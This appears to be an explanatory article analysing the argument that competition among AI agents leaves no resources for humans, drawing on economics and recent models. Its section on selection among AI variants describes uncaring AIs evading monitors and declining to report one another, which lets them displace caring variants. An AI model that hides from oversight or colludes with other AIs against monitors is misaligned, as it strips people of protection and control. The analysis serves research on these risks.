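# The zero-slack assumption in arguments that AI competition leaves no room for humans

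## The argument that competition among AIs leaves nothing for humans

The zero-slack assumption is a premise in some arguments about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. Writers who accept it picture a future economy in which many AI agents (software systems that hold resources, trade and act on their own account) compete so hard that none has resources left to support people. An agent has slack if it can spend resources on something other than staying competitive and still not be driven out by rivals. A baker who has to open every day to cover the flour bill, for example, has no slack.

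Much of the debate about AI risk concerns the goals that AI systems will have, but the zero-slack argument hardly depends on them. According to the argument, even an agent that cared a great deal about humans would lose out to a less generous agent, which would take over its resources. The argument has four steps.

1. Many AI agents compete for customers, energy, computing power and other resources, and no authority stands over them that could restrain the rivalry.
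2. Competition removes every avoidable cost, because an agent that bears such a cost loses ground to an otherwise equal agent that does not.
3. Once AI does all human work better and more cheaply, humans add nothing to production. Human upkeep, meaning the resources an AI agent gives to humans beyond what it gets back from them, is then an avoidable cost.
4. Human upkeep therefore disappears, whatever the agents would have preferred.

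The first step leaves out futures in which a single AI system or a strong government controls everything. The third holds only while humans supply nothing that AI agents need. The argument depends most on the word "every" in the second step, since competition that removed most avoidable costs might still leave enough for people to live on.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He described futures in which agents that spend resources on their own enjoyment lose out to agents that spend everything on multiplying. Evolution then keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed what evolution rewards could prevent this.

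Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, popularized the idea in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He uses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, as a name for any contest in which the competitors all give up something they value and end up in the same relative position as before. In one of his examples, rats colonize an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. When they multiply to ten thousand, food runs short, and one sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, so eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out.

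Alexander names four things that have so far kept human life from going the same way: spare resources, physical limits on how far exploitation is profitable, markets and elections that reward serving people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will be enough. His coffee plantation example comes closest to the third step of the argument. The plantation has to offer tolerable wages or nobody would work there, but once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, it is no longer under pressure to keep the workers content. He also takes "nothing" literally. He considers a settlement in which humans would keep a single galaxy and give up the rest of the universe, and replies that even this could not hold under blind competition.

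Bostrom's agents and Alexander's rats give up their own pleasures, whereas the AI version of the argument is about AIs giving resources to humans. This difference makes humans' position worse. Leisure may survive competition because it can make a worker more productive (Alexander's point about physical limits), but giving resources to people who are assumed to contribute nothing has no such benefit.

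The more recent versions concern institutions and present-day AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how growing reliance on AI could gradually erode human influence. It builds partly on a 2015 paper in which Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free, locally and for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. It also discusses a 2018 paper in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether AI that replaces human labor and multiplies quickly could bring back Malthusian conditions (population growing until it presses on the available resources), so that basic necessities become too expensive for humans and humans become too weak to preserve their property rights. The loss of property rights matters because human upkeep covers only what humans receive for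 nothing. People who still owned land or shares could live on the income without anybody's generosity, so to conclude that nothing is left for humans, the argument must show that they would lose their property as well as their upkeep.

Lo and Zhao (2026) model the argument mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The competitors are AI lineages, groups of AI instances that share the same weights and infrastructure. An "aligned" instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, and a "self-directed" instance puts everything into its own replication. In the model's version of the argument's second step, natural selection cannot favor helping merely because it makes humanity richer or more numerous, since every lineage shares that benefit but only the helpful lineage gives up resources to provide it.

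In the model, helping humans can also survive competition. Instances that share weights and hardware can fail together, and afterwards they may depend on humans to restore them. If humans preferentially restore the instances that helped them, helping works as insurance, slowing a lineage's growth in ordinary times but saving it after a shared failure. Lo and Zhao find two thresholds for the case in which restoration is all that humans provide. Selection favors no helping at all if humans' accuracy in telling helpful instances from unhelpful ones falls below a minimum, or if AI's capacity for self-repair, relative to what humans can do, exceeds a maximum. The second limit applies even if human judgment is perfect. Where some helping does survive, there may be too little of it to keep humans alive. These results come from a model whose growth rules are not based on data. Still, they make the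 third step more precise, since help to humans is not an avoidable burden so long as humans control something that AI lineages need and hand it out selectively.

Another criticism concerns the kind of selection involved. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals became selfish and domineering because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful to people, which should produce the opposite character. This seems largely right about the present. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step toward a training objective, and humans choose the objective. But the same paper says that other pressures could come to matter more, such as developers and users discarding models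 that perform poorly after release, and that contact with other adaptive agents could strengthen such pressures. Users who discard models are still selecting for usefulness to users, so this change alone would not produce the zero-slack world. The first step of the argument, however, concerns a later stage, in which agents support themselves by dealing with one another. Humans would no longer be the customers, so selection for usefulness to customers would no longer protect them.

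### The reply that competition is imperfect

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, answered Alexander in 2019. He argued that perfect competition would destroy everything of value, but a great deal of value remains, so competition must be imperfect. He uses "perfect competition" in the economists' sense of a model market with many sellers of one identical product, free entry and exit, and full information.

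In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi argues that value remains by going through Alexander's fourteen examples and finding that most of them turn out better in practice than on paper. Poison does not keep turning up in the coffee. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage. People in most Malthusian traps have had some life outside work, and most countries hold their military budgets to a tolerable share of the economy. He offers no data, and a critic could dispute several items. But he is attacking the universal claim that an agent must sacrifice anything it can trade for more competitive strength, so a few sound exceptions are enough to refute it. He thinks people arrive at this claim by treating competition as effectively perfect, at least over time.

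By Zvi's own account, this does not extend very far into a world of AI agents. He says that the defiance which has worked until now "won't cut it against an AGI" (an artificial general intelligence, able to do the full range of human intellectual work) or any comparably strong optimizing process. He also grants that a static and technologically mature world might differ from ours. At present, a society or company that sacrifices everything to short-term advantage neglects its long-term investments, and eventually a shock brings it down and lets others start afresh. If shocks became rare, this would happen less often. Alexander expects the present respite to end as technology advances and new ways of copying agents use up the spare resources, so the two writers disagree more about the present than about a future with much more powerful technology.

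The reply also leaves it unclear which imperfections protect value, because present prosperity is consistent with more than one explanation. Value may survive mainly because human workers are hard to monitor and need rest, in which case AI could remove the protection by replacing them. It may instead survive because some people own land that nobody can reproduce, and AI would change that much less.

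Zvi accepts that perfect competition would destroy all value and denies only that competition is perfect. But the claim that it would destroy all value doesn't follow from the economists' definition of perfect competition, and this is a further problem for both writers.

### What "zero" refers to

Economists define profit more narrowly than accountants do. Suppose an AI agent sells translations using $1,000 worth of machines that it owns. In a year it takes in $600 and spends $500 on electricity, repairs and everything else it buys, and the repairs keep the machines at their full value. An accountant would report a profit of $100. But the agent could have sold the machines and invested the $1,000 in another venture of equal risk, which would have paid 5 percent, or $50 a year. That $50 is the normal return, which is what capital earns in its best alternative use. Economists count it as a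 cost of making translations because owners who cannot get it will take their capital elsewhere. Economic profit is revenue minus all costs, including the normal return, so the agent's economic profit is $50.

If the translation market becomes perfectly competitive, newcomers enter because $1,000 earns $100 in translation and only $50 elsewhere. The price falls until the agent's yearly sales bring in $550. Economic profit is then zero and nobody has a reason to enter or leave, but the agent still collects $50 a year.

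The agent may collect more if it also owns a site on a cold river that saves it $20 a year in cooling, and no rival can find or build another. New competitors cannot eliminate this $20, because they have to cool their machines the expensive way and the price has to cover their costs. The $20 is rent, which is income from owning something scarce, above what is needed to keep it in use. An economist would count it as a cost of the translation business, because the agent could lease the site to somebody else for $20, and would again report an economic profit of zero.

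| Dollars per year | Before entry | After entry | After entry, with the river site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 600 | 550 | 550 |
| Bills | 500 | 500 | 480 |
| Left for the owner | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| of which normal return | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| of which rent | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| of which economic profit | 50 | 0 | 0 |

"No slack" can mean three things in this market. Zero profit means price equals full cost, as it does in the last two columns. Zero waste means everyone produces at the lowest possible cost. Zero discretion means survivors can spend only on their own growth.

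Zero profit alone does not rule out human upkeep. If every translation agent spends $30 a year on a few human employees it does not need, its bills are now $530, sales settle at $580, economic profit is zero, and customers pay for the employees through higher prices. This lasts until a newcomer does without the employees and charges less. With free entry and full information, someone eventually will, so in the long run the textbook model yields zero waste as well as zero profit, and upkeep that raises the price of the product disappears.

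But the agent can instead run the business at least cost, sell at the going price, collect its $50, and give $30 of that to humans. Its costs and price match those of its rivals, so customers have no reason to leave, and next year its machines are still worth $1,000. This gift is compatible with both zero profit and zero waste. Only zero discretion would rule it out, and the theory of perfect competition does not imply zero discretion, because it is about prices and production and leaves owners free to use their income as they like.

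Alexander moves between these meanings without saying so. His garment maker cannot raise wages because his clothes would become more expensive and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him, which is a case of zero waste. The rats face zero discretion. No customer punishes a rat for composing, but the sects that compose leave fewer survivors. Alexander treats companies as another example of what happened to the rats. Zvi inherits this step when he grants that perfect competition would destroy all value, although he does argue for it. His argument depends on the return on capital itself falling to zero.

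A defender of the zero-slack argument must therefore identify a process other than price competition that takes resources from any agent that spends part of its income on humans. The defender must also show that this process would end all such spending before growth, law or the ownership of scarce things could interrupt it.

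## What owners keep when profits are zero

The zero-profit result depends on owners being free to move their capital to wherever it earns most. Suppose a product sells for *p* per unit, and each unit requires *c* in spending on energy, materials, wages and repairs. Producing one unit a year also takes *k* of capital. If the normal return on capital is *r*, the full cost of a unit is *c* + *rk*, and the economic profit on it is *p* − *c* − *rk*.

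When the price is above full cost, capital in this market earns (*p* − *c*)/*k*, which is more than *r*, so people with capital elsewhere gain by moving it in. This increases supply and lowers the price. Entry stops when *p* equals *c* + *rk*, because capital then earns only *r*, the same as elsewhere. If too many people enter and the price drops below full cost, owners stop replacing worn-out machines, supply shrinks and the price recovers.

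Once this process settles on a price, an owner with capital *K* still receives *rK* a year after paying her bills. Landowners also collect rent. If production needs land and land is limited, newcomers bid against each other for sites, so part of what they hoped to earn goes into higher rents instead of lower prices. Their economic profit still ends at zero, but landowners can spend the extra rent as they like.

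### A gift of 1 out of 5

An owner has capital of 100 in a market where the normal return is 5 percent. She sells 50 worth of goods a year and pays bills of 45. The 5 she has left equals the normal return on her capital, so her economic profit is zero. She gives 1 of the 5 to humans.

She can still match her rivals' prices, like the translation agent that gave away part of its $50, but she has less to reinvest. If she and a rival of the same size both reinvest everything they have left, she ends the year with 104 and the rival with 105, so her share of the market's capital slowly falls. But her capital shrinks only if she gives away more than 5. A shareholder who lives on her dividends also has less to reinvest, and nobody expects price competition to ruin her.

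The gift can also raise production costs, as when the owner keeps a few humans on the payroll who contribute nothing, at a cost of 1 a year. Her bills rise to 46, and she can't charge more because her rivals sell at the old price, so she earns 4 on her capital of 100. The translation agents described earlier passed such a cost on to their customers until a newcomer undercut them, but this owner pays it herself. A textbook owner would move the capital to where it earns 5, but nothing compels this owner to do so. Her sales cover her bills, including repairs, so she can carry on at a return of 4 percent for as long as she is content with it.

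She cannot carry on if she borrowed the whole 100 at 5 percent. She then owes 5 a year and earns 4. If the lender added each shortfall to the loan, she would owe about 113 after ten years, against machines worth 100, and few lenders would wait that long. With a smaller loan the outcome depends on its size:

| Borrowed at 5 percent | Earnings after the gift | Interest | Left for the owner | Return on her own capital |
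|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 percent |
| 50 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 percent |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | −1 | she has none |

An owner who borrowed all her capital could not support the humans by taking them off the payroll and giving them the money directly, because she would earn 5, owe 5 and have nothing to give. Whether an owner can give therefore depends more on who owns the capital than on the form of the gift. An AI agent that owns its machines has some discretion over how to use the normal return on them, even at zero profit. An agent that runs a much larger business with other people's money may have none, because its lenders and investors expect that return.

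### Employers who pay for a preference

Economists studying racial discrimination worked out what happens to owners who accept lower earnings to satisfy a preference. The preference to discriminate is ugly, but the same reasoning applies to an owner who wants to support humans.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treated prejudice as something an employer pays for. Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*, write his model as V = π − *dL*, where V is the employer's overall satisfaction, π is his money profit, *L* is the number of black workers he employs, and *d* is his distaste for employing each of them, measured in money. In the model, black and white workers are equally productive. The employer acts as if a black worker cost that worker's wage plus *d*, so he hires only white workers if their wage is lower than that sum.

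In the short run, the least prejudiced employers hire the black workers, pay them less than white workers earn, and make more money than their rivals. The wage gap equals the *d* of the most prejudiced employer who still hires black workers, so the average level of prejudice doesn't determine it.

In the long run, however, the employers with lower costs can expand. According to the Open University's account of the model, their higher profits also attract more employers of the same kind, which pushes the price down until the discriminating firms have to close. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore objected, in a remark that Charles and Guryan quote, that the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain". Becker himself thought competition would strongly reduce discrimination without eliminating it, partly because an unprejudiced employer may have prejudiced customers,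 according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*. Customers can pay for their own preferences, so an AI agent whose customers wanted humans to be supported could charge them for that support.

A firm does not automatically close if its owner uses her own capital, as the example of the 4 percent return showed, but somebody may offer to buy her out. *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (Salamanca and Feld, 2016) traces to Becker the argument that a firm survives in the long run only if no other firm can buy and run it. A sale goes through if the buyer's profit would exceed everything the seller gets from the firm, including non-monetary satisfaction.

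In the example, a business that earns 4 a year is worth 80 to an investor who can get 5 percent elsewhere. A buyer who intends to drop the costly preference expects 5 a year and can pay up to 100. Becker's employer gains by selling at that price, because 100 invested at 5 percent earns him 5 a year instead of 4. He took no pleasure in hiring the more expensive workers and only wanted to avoid the others, which he can do just as well by owning no firm.

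In *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials* (1982), Matthew Goldberg replaced the model's dislike of black workers with favouritism towards white ones, whom the employer enjoys having around. An owner who earns 4 and gets enjoyment worth at least 1 to her is no worse off than an owner who earns 5. A buyer who can get only 5 out of the firm cannot offer enough to make her want to sell. Goldberg concluded that firms with and without the preference can both survive in the long run.

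Salamanca and Feld put both preferences into a single model and also find that competition removes firms that dislike a group and leaves those that favour one. They add that a strong enough preference turns money profit negative and ruins a firm even in the short run. The owner in the example reaches that point when the humans on her payroll cost her more than 5.

Becker's employer and Goldberg's can hire the same people at the same wages, but their outcomes are opposite because they differ in what they would lose by selling. An AI agent that wants humans to do well resembles Goldberg's employer. An agent that only dislikes abandoning humans itself may be closer to Becker's, because it could avoid doing so by selling to a buyer who will abandon them.

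Charles and Guryan point out that economists who expect a prejudiced employer in Becker's model to shut down usually forget that he would then have to take a job, perhaps alongside the people he wanted to avoid. If he would still be prejudiced as an employee, he may prefer to keep his firm. Similarly, an agent that cares what happens to humans after a sale has a reason not to sell, or to ask for more than the buyer can pay.

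Support for humans also has an advantage over favouritism in hiring, because an owner can provide it without running a business. Charles and Guryan observe that Goldberg's employers pay for their favouritism out of the return on their own capital or labour, as they would for any other consumption, except that nobody sells this kind separately. If an owner who supports humans sells her business for 100 and the buyer ends the payroll, she can invest the money at 5 percent, give 1 a year to humans and have 4 left, as before.

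A buyer can do more harm if other people own part of the firm. Suppose the owner holds 40 of 100 shares and investors who don't care about humans hold the other 60. While the payroll gift lasts, each share pays 0.04 a year and is worth 0.80. A buyer who plans to end the gift can offer 0.90 a share, and the investors will accept. He then controls the firm and dismisses the humans. The original owner still has her 40 shares, which now pay her a total of 2 a year. She can give away as much of that as she likes, but she can no longer give away the other investors' money.

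### Whether the return on capital falls to zero

All of this assumes a normal return above zero. Zvi argues that there would be none if every market were perfectly competitive. In *Perfect Competition*, the sequel to *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he says that capital in such markets bears no risk and so earns only the risk-free rate, the return on an investment that cannot lose money. If a closed economy had only such markets and capital were not in short supply, no other investment would keep this rate above zero. In this outcome, which he describes as "a Disneyland with no children", wages fall to bare subsistence and any action that is less than optimal permanently uses up capital.

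If Zvi is right, the owner in the example earns nothing on her 100, which would leave her almost no discretion over how to spend it. Giving away 1 a year would use up the capital in a century, or sooner if she also has to live on it.

Zvi has a point about the missing alternatives. If every alternative use of capital is another market of the same kind, the definition of the normal return doesn't settle how high it is. But the return isn't necessarily zero, because it depends on how scarce capital is. As long as one more machine adds more to output than it costs to run and replace, somebody will pay to use it. A reader of the essay objected on these grounds that the return would reach zero only if capital were massively abundant, and perfect competition alone doesn't make it so. Zvi concedes much of this in his proviso about short supply.

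Zvi's other reason is that the supply of capital must stay constant over time. That may be true of a static economy, but an owner who earns a 5 percent return and spends all of it also keeps her capital constant. For the return to reach zero, owners would have to keep reinvesting until capital was so plentiful that another machine earned only the cost of replacing it. Owners who like to spend or give would normally stop before then. Zvi's argument therefore requires that owners who reinvest everything displace the rest.

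The objection about abundance loses some force when the workers are AIs. Readers pointed out that wages fall to subsistence only if people have more children whenever their incomes rise, which they generally haven't done for about two centuries. AI workers are easier to multiply, because their owners could make another copy whenever it paid for itself. That would push the price of AI labour towards the cost of running it. If AIs also built machines cheaply, capital could become abundant too.

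Another reader asked whether landowners would still collect rent, since land would remain scarce. Zvi answered that land is a capital good like any other. If other investments return nothing, people will bid up the price of land until it returns nothing either. Its owners would be very rich, but there would be few of them, so their wealth would not rescue everyone else.

This answer leaves out that land still provides income even as the rate of return approaches zero. The cold river site from the translation example brings in $20 a year. Buyers who can get 5 percent elsewhere will pay $400 for it. If the going return drops to 1 percent, they will pay $2,000, and at a tenth of a percent, $20,000. The return on the purchase price approaches zero because the price keeps rising, but the owner still receives $20 a year and can give that money away without losing the site. Zvi could be right that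 only a few people would have such income, but that would mean slack is concentrated among landowners, which is a weaker claim than that nobody would have any.

Readers also criticized Zvi's statement that perfect competition destroys all "producer surplus", the economic term for what sellers receive above the least they would have accepted. Sellers with lower costs than the rest, such as the agent on the river, keep some surplus under perfect competition. His statement is defensible if all sellers have the same costs and the normal return counts as a cost, because their surplus can then be zero in the long run. Even then, the owner in the example has her 5 a year. Later in the essay, he writes of people who have no surplus "of any kind" to spend. That doesn't follow from zero producer surplus, because a seller can receive only the least she would accept and still have an income.

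Zvi replied that he understood the textbook definitions and was describing a whole world of perfect competition rather than a single market. He later granted that his model was not the standard one and relied on more unstated assumptions than he had realized. He also said that his argument about value did not depend on profits alone. He argued that sufficiently powerful optimization for producing certain goods would sacrifice anything that didn't help produce them, including something essential. This may describe a business that has to keep its costs at the minimum, but it doesn't cover what its owners do with their income.

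### When producers cannot leave

Owners can earn less than the normal return for a time if they cannot leave the market. Zvi calls this super-perfect competition. The market has most features of perfect competition, including products that buyers treat as identical, but entry and exit are not free, and producers produce more than they would if they could leave. His examples include ride-hailing services and, at times in the past, airlines. In each case, too many companies paid a high price to enter because they hoped to dominate the market later.

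Suppose the owner spent 100 on machines that she could now sell for only 30, and the glut has reduced her earnings to 2 a year. If she sold the machines and invested the 30 at 5 percent, she would get 1.5 a year, so she stays in business, though she earns only 2 percent on the 100 she spent. She could still give away part of the 2, but much less than she could before. If she were losing money and could not close, any gift would make her capital run out sooner.

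In an ordinary market, this ends when the machines wear out and their owners don't replace them. It can last longer if hopeful newcomers keep arriving or if someone forces producers to continue. Zvi thinks that in many of Alexander's examples, the participants had no choice about taking part. Where these examples fit the zero-slack argument, they fit because the participants can't leave, whereas perfect competition as economists define it leaves owners free to exit.

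### Where zero profit leaves almost no discretion

Owners can therefore keep some discretion when profits are zero, though in some cases they have almost none. This is clearest when capital is borrowed, because creditors are entitled to the whole normal return and a borrower with little capital of her own can hardly give anything. Similarly, if a firm's shareholders don't all share a preference for supporting humans, a hostile buyer can take over and end any support that some of them were paying for. If the normal return were zero, owners of capital could give only the capital itself, though landowners could still give from their rents.

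Which of these cases an AI economy would resemble depends on facts outside the theory of perfect competition, such as whether AI agents own what they use or manage it for others, and how abundant capital becomes. An agent that owns its capital and earns a positive return on it can support humans even when its profit is zero, but it gives up some growth to do so.

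## How agents that spend on humans lose ground to agents that do not

A generous owner gives up only a little growth in any one year, but the loss compounds. If she and a rival each start with capital of 100 and earn 5% a year, and she gives away a fifth of her earnings while the rival gives away nothing, after 72 years she has about 1,700 and the rival has about 3,400. She is then half as rich as the rival, even though she has lost no customers and has no debts.

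This is selection by growth, the process by which agents that reinvest more come to hold a larger share of all resources. Alexander's artistic rats disappeared in this way. Selection by growth extends the zero-slack argument to spending that price competition does not penalize. Competitors cannot undercut an owner for giving away her private income, but the gift slows her growth as much as spending the same amount to keep unneeded humans on the payroll.

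### How fast a giver falls behind

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same constant return, *r*. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a fraction *c* of its return on humans and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows at *r*(1 − *c*). After *t* years, the second agent's wealth divided by the first's is *e*^(−*crt*), where *e* is about 2.718. This ratio halves every 0.693/(*cr*) years.

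This calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published model. It assumes that the gift brings the giver nothing in return, that neither agent spends on anything else, and that growth continues without interruption. The table compares an ordinary return of 5 percent a year with 30 percent, a rate chosen to represent a very fast-growing AI economy. Returns compound continuously, so at the lower return a gift of 20 percent halves the ratio in 69 years, rather than the 72 it would take with annual compounding.

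| Part of the return given away | Years to halve the ratio at 5 percent | Years to halve it at 30 percent | Growth of the rival's wealth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,386 | 231 | about 10³⁰-fold |
| 10 percent | 139 | 23 | 1,024-fold |
| 20 percent | 69 | 12 | 32-fold |
| 50 percent | 28 | 5 | 4-fold |

The last column is the same at any rate of return because how far a giver falls behind depends on how much its rival has grown, not on how long that growth took. An agent that gives away 1 percent of its return falls to half its rival's wealth only after the rival's wealth has doubled a hundred times, while an agent that gives away half falls that far after two doublings. The argument that selection by growth removes even small gifts therefore depends on an enormous amount of growth, and physical limits might end growth well before that.

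The giver's share of the two agents' combined wealth falls, but its own wealth keeps growing as long as *c* is below 100 percent. In the opening example, the owner's yearly gift has grown from 1 to about 17 by the time her rival is twice as rich. People who live on the gift are better off than when she started, if prices haven't changed.

Prices might change, however. Growth can multiply translations or machines, but not scarce inputs such as land. Scarce inputs are things that production needs, that nobody can produce at will, and that one user can use only by denying them to others. If agents bid for a fixed amount of land in proportion to their wealth, a giver whose share of the wealth falls also gets a falling share of the land, however rich it becomes in other ways. A falling share of wealth therefore threatens humans mainly through their need for scarce inputs and through whatever power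 comes with relative wealth.

The comparison also depends on what the rival does with its money. An agent that spends 1 percent of its return on humans gains on a rival that spends 3 percent on monuments to itself. Greater skill can also make up for this spending. An agent that gives away 1 percent of its return keeps pace with a rival earning 30 percent if it earns 30.3 percent. A defender of the argument can answer that, among a large number of agents, some will be just as skilled as the giver and spend nothing on humans or monuments. Those agents will eventually dominate, though it may take a long time before their advantage stands out from other differences in return.

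### When keeping humans costs a fixed amount

An agent that supports a fixed number of people at a fixed standard of living doesn't need to spend more as it gets richer. Let *W* be its starting wealth and *k* the fixed sum it spends on humans each year. Its wealth after *t* years is *k*/*r* + (*W* − *k*/*r*)exp(*rt*), and the rival's is *W*exp(*rt*). The ratio of its wealth to the rival's approaches 1 − *k*/(*rW*).

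The result makes sense because a sum of *k*/*r*, invested at the rate *r*, would pay for the humans forever. The agent is in the same position as if it had set this sum aside on the first day and competed with the rest. With starting wealth of 100, a return of 30 percent and upkeep of 1 a year, it would have to set aside 3.3. It falls about 3 percent behind its rival and stays there. If it instead always gave the humans a thirtieth of its return, starting at the same 1 a year, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's would halve every 69 years without limit.

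The same upkeep of 1 a year sets the agent back much further when returns are low. At 5 percent, the agent's wealth settles at 80 percent of its rival's, and at 2 percent it settles at half. At 1 percent, the upkeep takes the whole return, so the agent's wealth stays at 100 while its rival's keeps growing. If capital earned nothing, the upkeep would eventually use it up. A fixed cost is therefore a limited disadvantage only under steady growth.

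The cost may also rise over time, since keeping a person alive becomes more expensive if richer agents bid up the price of land and energy. If the bill starts at 1 and grows by 20 percent a year while capital earns 30 percent, the agent's loss relative to its rival never exceeds 10 percent. But if the bill grows by 30 percent a year, as fast as the rival's wealth, the agent loses one percentage point of its relative position every year and is bankrupt after a century. This is worse than giving away a fixed fraction of its return, because the bill keeps growing as the agent falls behind.

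Whether faster-growing agents can displace agents that spend on humans depends largely on whether the cost of supporting humans rises more slowly than wealth does.

### Selection among AI variants when someone punishes selfishness

The race described so far includes no penalty for agents that give humans nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds punishment. Much of the paper concerns bargaining between humans and AI, but one part treats AI as a population of variants that people or other AIs copy, modify and retire.

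In this part of the model, a caring variant leaves humans a share *x*ₐ of its resources and keeps the rest. An uncaring variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it loses a fraction σ*q* on average. Variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A few uncaring variants can therefore spread through a caring population if σ*q* is less than *x*ₐ, that is, if they lose less to punishment on average than caring variants leave to humans. Without monitors, the model reduces to the growth race. Punishment includes any loss a variant suffers for being uncaring, such as when its developers retire it or its customers leave.

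Suppose caring variants spend 10 percent of their resources on humans, and monitors catch 30 percent of uncaring variants and take half of what each one has. Uncaring variants then lose 15 percent on average, which is more than caring variants spend, so the uncaring variants die out. If uncaring variants became better at hiding and monitors caught only 15 percent of them, they would lose 7.5 percent on average and would take over.

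The outcome also depends on who the monitors are. If they come from the AI population itself, and uncaring AIs don't report one another, detection becomes rarer as uncaring variants spread. Mohseni writes this as *q* = *q*₀(1 − *z*), where *z* is the uncaring share of the population and *q*₀ is the detection rate when that share is close to zero. The tipping point is *z* = 1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀), which is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or one third, with the numbers above. If uncaring variants make up 20 percent of the population, monitors catch 24 percent of them, the expected punishment is 12 percent, and the uncaring share shrinks. At 40 percent, the expected punishment is 9 percent, and the uncaring share grows until no caring variants are left. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

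Mohseni also ran a simulation that follows AI from heavy dependence on humans to complete independence. Its five AI variants care about humans to different degrees. The most caring ones act as monitors, and detection gets worse as AI becomes more capable. When the mix of variants stays fixed, humans on average fall below their pre-AI standard of living 75 percent of the way along this path. This happens at 68 percent with slow selection and at 29 percent with the fastest selection tried. Mohseni chose the parameters rather than estimating them, so the figures show only that selection can make the decline come earlier.

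This argument assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep, which Mohseni lists among the things the paper assumes without showing. The assumption could be wrong if people chose which systems to copy on other grounds, or if investors gave a caring variant money to expand. Economists have also criticized the replicator equation, which follows from this assumption. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, suspect that researchers often choose it "simply because it is there", but they were criticizing models in which traders copy one another's behaviour. The equation is better justified in a model of accumulating resources, because an agent that keeps more has more to invest.

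### Care that AIs leave to one another

Even if many AIs care about humans, they may not all contribute to supporting them. An AI that wants humans to do well benefits when another AI supports them, so each would rather leave that to the others. This makes human welfare what economists call a public good, because everyone who values it benefits no matter who provides it. Mohseni shows that an AI in this situation gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has.

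Suppose AI *A* wants humans to have at least 10 percent of all output and AI *B* would be satisfied with 5 percent. They start with equal resources. *A* gives humans 10 percent, and *B* gives nothing because humans already have more than the 5 percent it wants for them. *B* therefore grows faster. Eventually *A*'s share of output falls below 10 percent, and humans receive less than 10 percent even though *A* gives them all it has. When the human share falls to 5 percent, *B* begins to contribute and the decline stops.

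If a third AI cares nothing for humans, it keeps everything it produces, so *B* gradually falls behind in turn and the human share falls towards zero. In this kind of model, humans end up with roughly what the least caring AI that holds resources is willing to give them.

Mohseni's theorem concerns the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. If at least one AI with resources cares too little about humans to provide that share on its own, the human share falls to that level or below in finite time. The theorem doesn't specify how many years this takes or imply that humans get nothing. It also depends on AIs caring to different degrees. If they all care equally, each can give the same fraction of its resources, in which case none gains on the others and the human share holds steady.

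### What economists have proved about market selection

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition selects for those who accumulate the most. The dispute began with firms. Critics of the textbook theory had pointed out that managers lack the information needed to maximize profits. Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) replied that it doesn't matter whether managers try to maximize them. A firm that happens to behave like a profit maximizer prospers and can expand, while other firms lose resources unless outsiders supply more.

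This argument doesn't always hold in formal models. Blume and Easley describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) on firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they will pay their owners. Such firms almost certainly fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely. Paying out that much leaves a firm with limited reserves, and a run of bad years eventually uses them up. After a long time, practically none of the surviving firms will have been maximizing profits. The survivors' extra reserves aren't slack, because the firms need them to survive, but the result shows that the most profitable policy can differ from the safest one.

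The most precise theorems concern investors. Blume and Easley (1992) studied rules for saving and investing, and Alvaro Sandroni (2000) examined which investors survive when some predict better than others. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, survival depends only on how accurate an investor's beliefs are and how patient the investor is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor β, the weight that someone puts on consumption next year compared with this year.

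In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) combine patience and accuracy of beliefs into a survival index. For events that follow fixed probabilities, such as repeated coin tosses, the index of investor *i* is log β*ᵢ* − *Iᵢ*. The discount factor β*ᵢ* is higher for more patient investors, and *Iᵢ* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. *Iᵢ* is the sum over all events *s* of ρ*ₛ* log(ρ*ₛ*/ρ*ₛⁱ*), where ρ*ₛ* is the true probability of *s* and ρ*ₛⁱ* is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero for an investor whose beliefs are correct. An investor with a lower index than someone else vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

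For this theorem, spending on humans counts as consumption. In the simplest version of the model, each investor consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every year. Suppose a giver with correct beliefs spends 3 percent of its wealth a year, so its index is log 0.97, or −0.030. A rival spends only 2 percent but believes that a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Its impatience and its mistaken belief each contribute −0.020 to its index, which totals about −0.041. If these are the only two investors, the rival vanishes even though it spends a smaller share of its wealth. If the rival corrected its beliefs, the giver would vanish instead.

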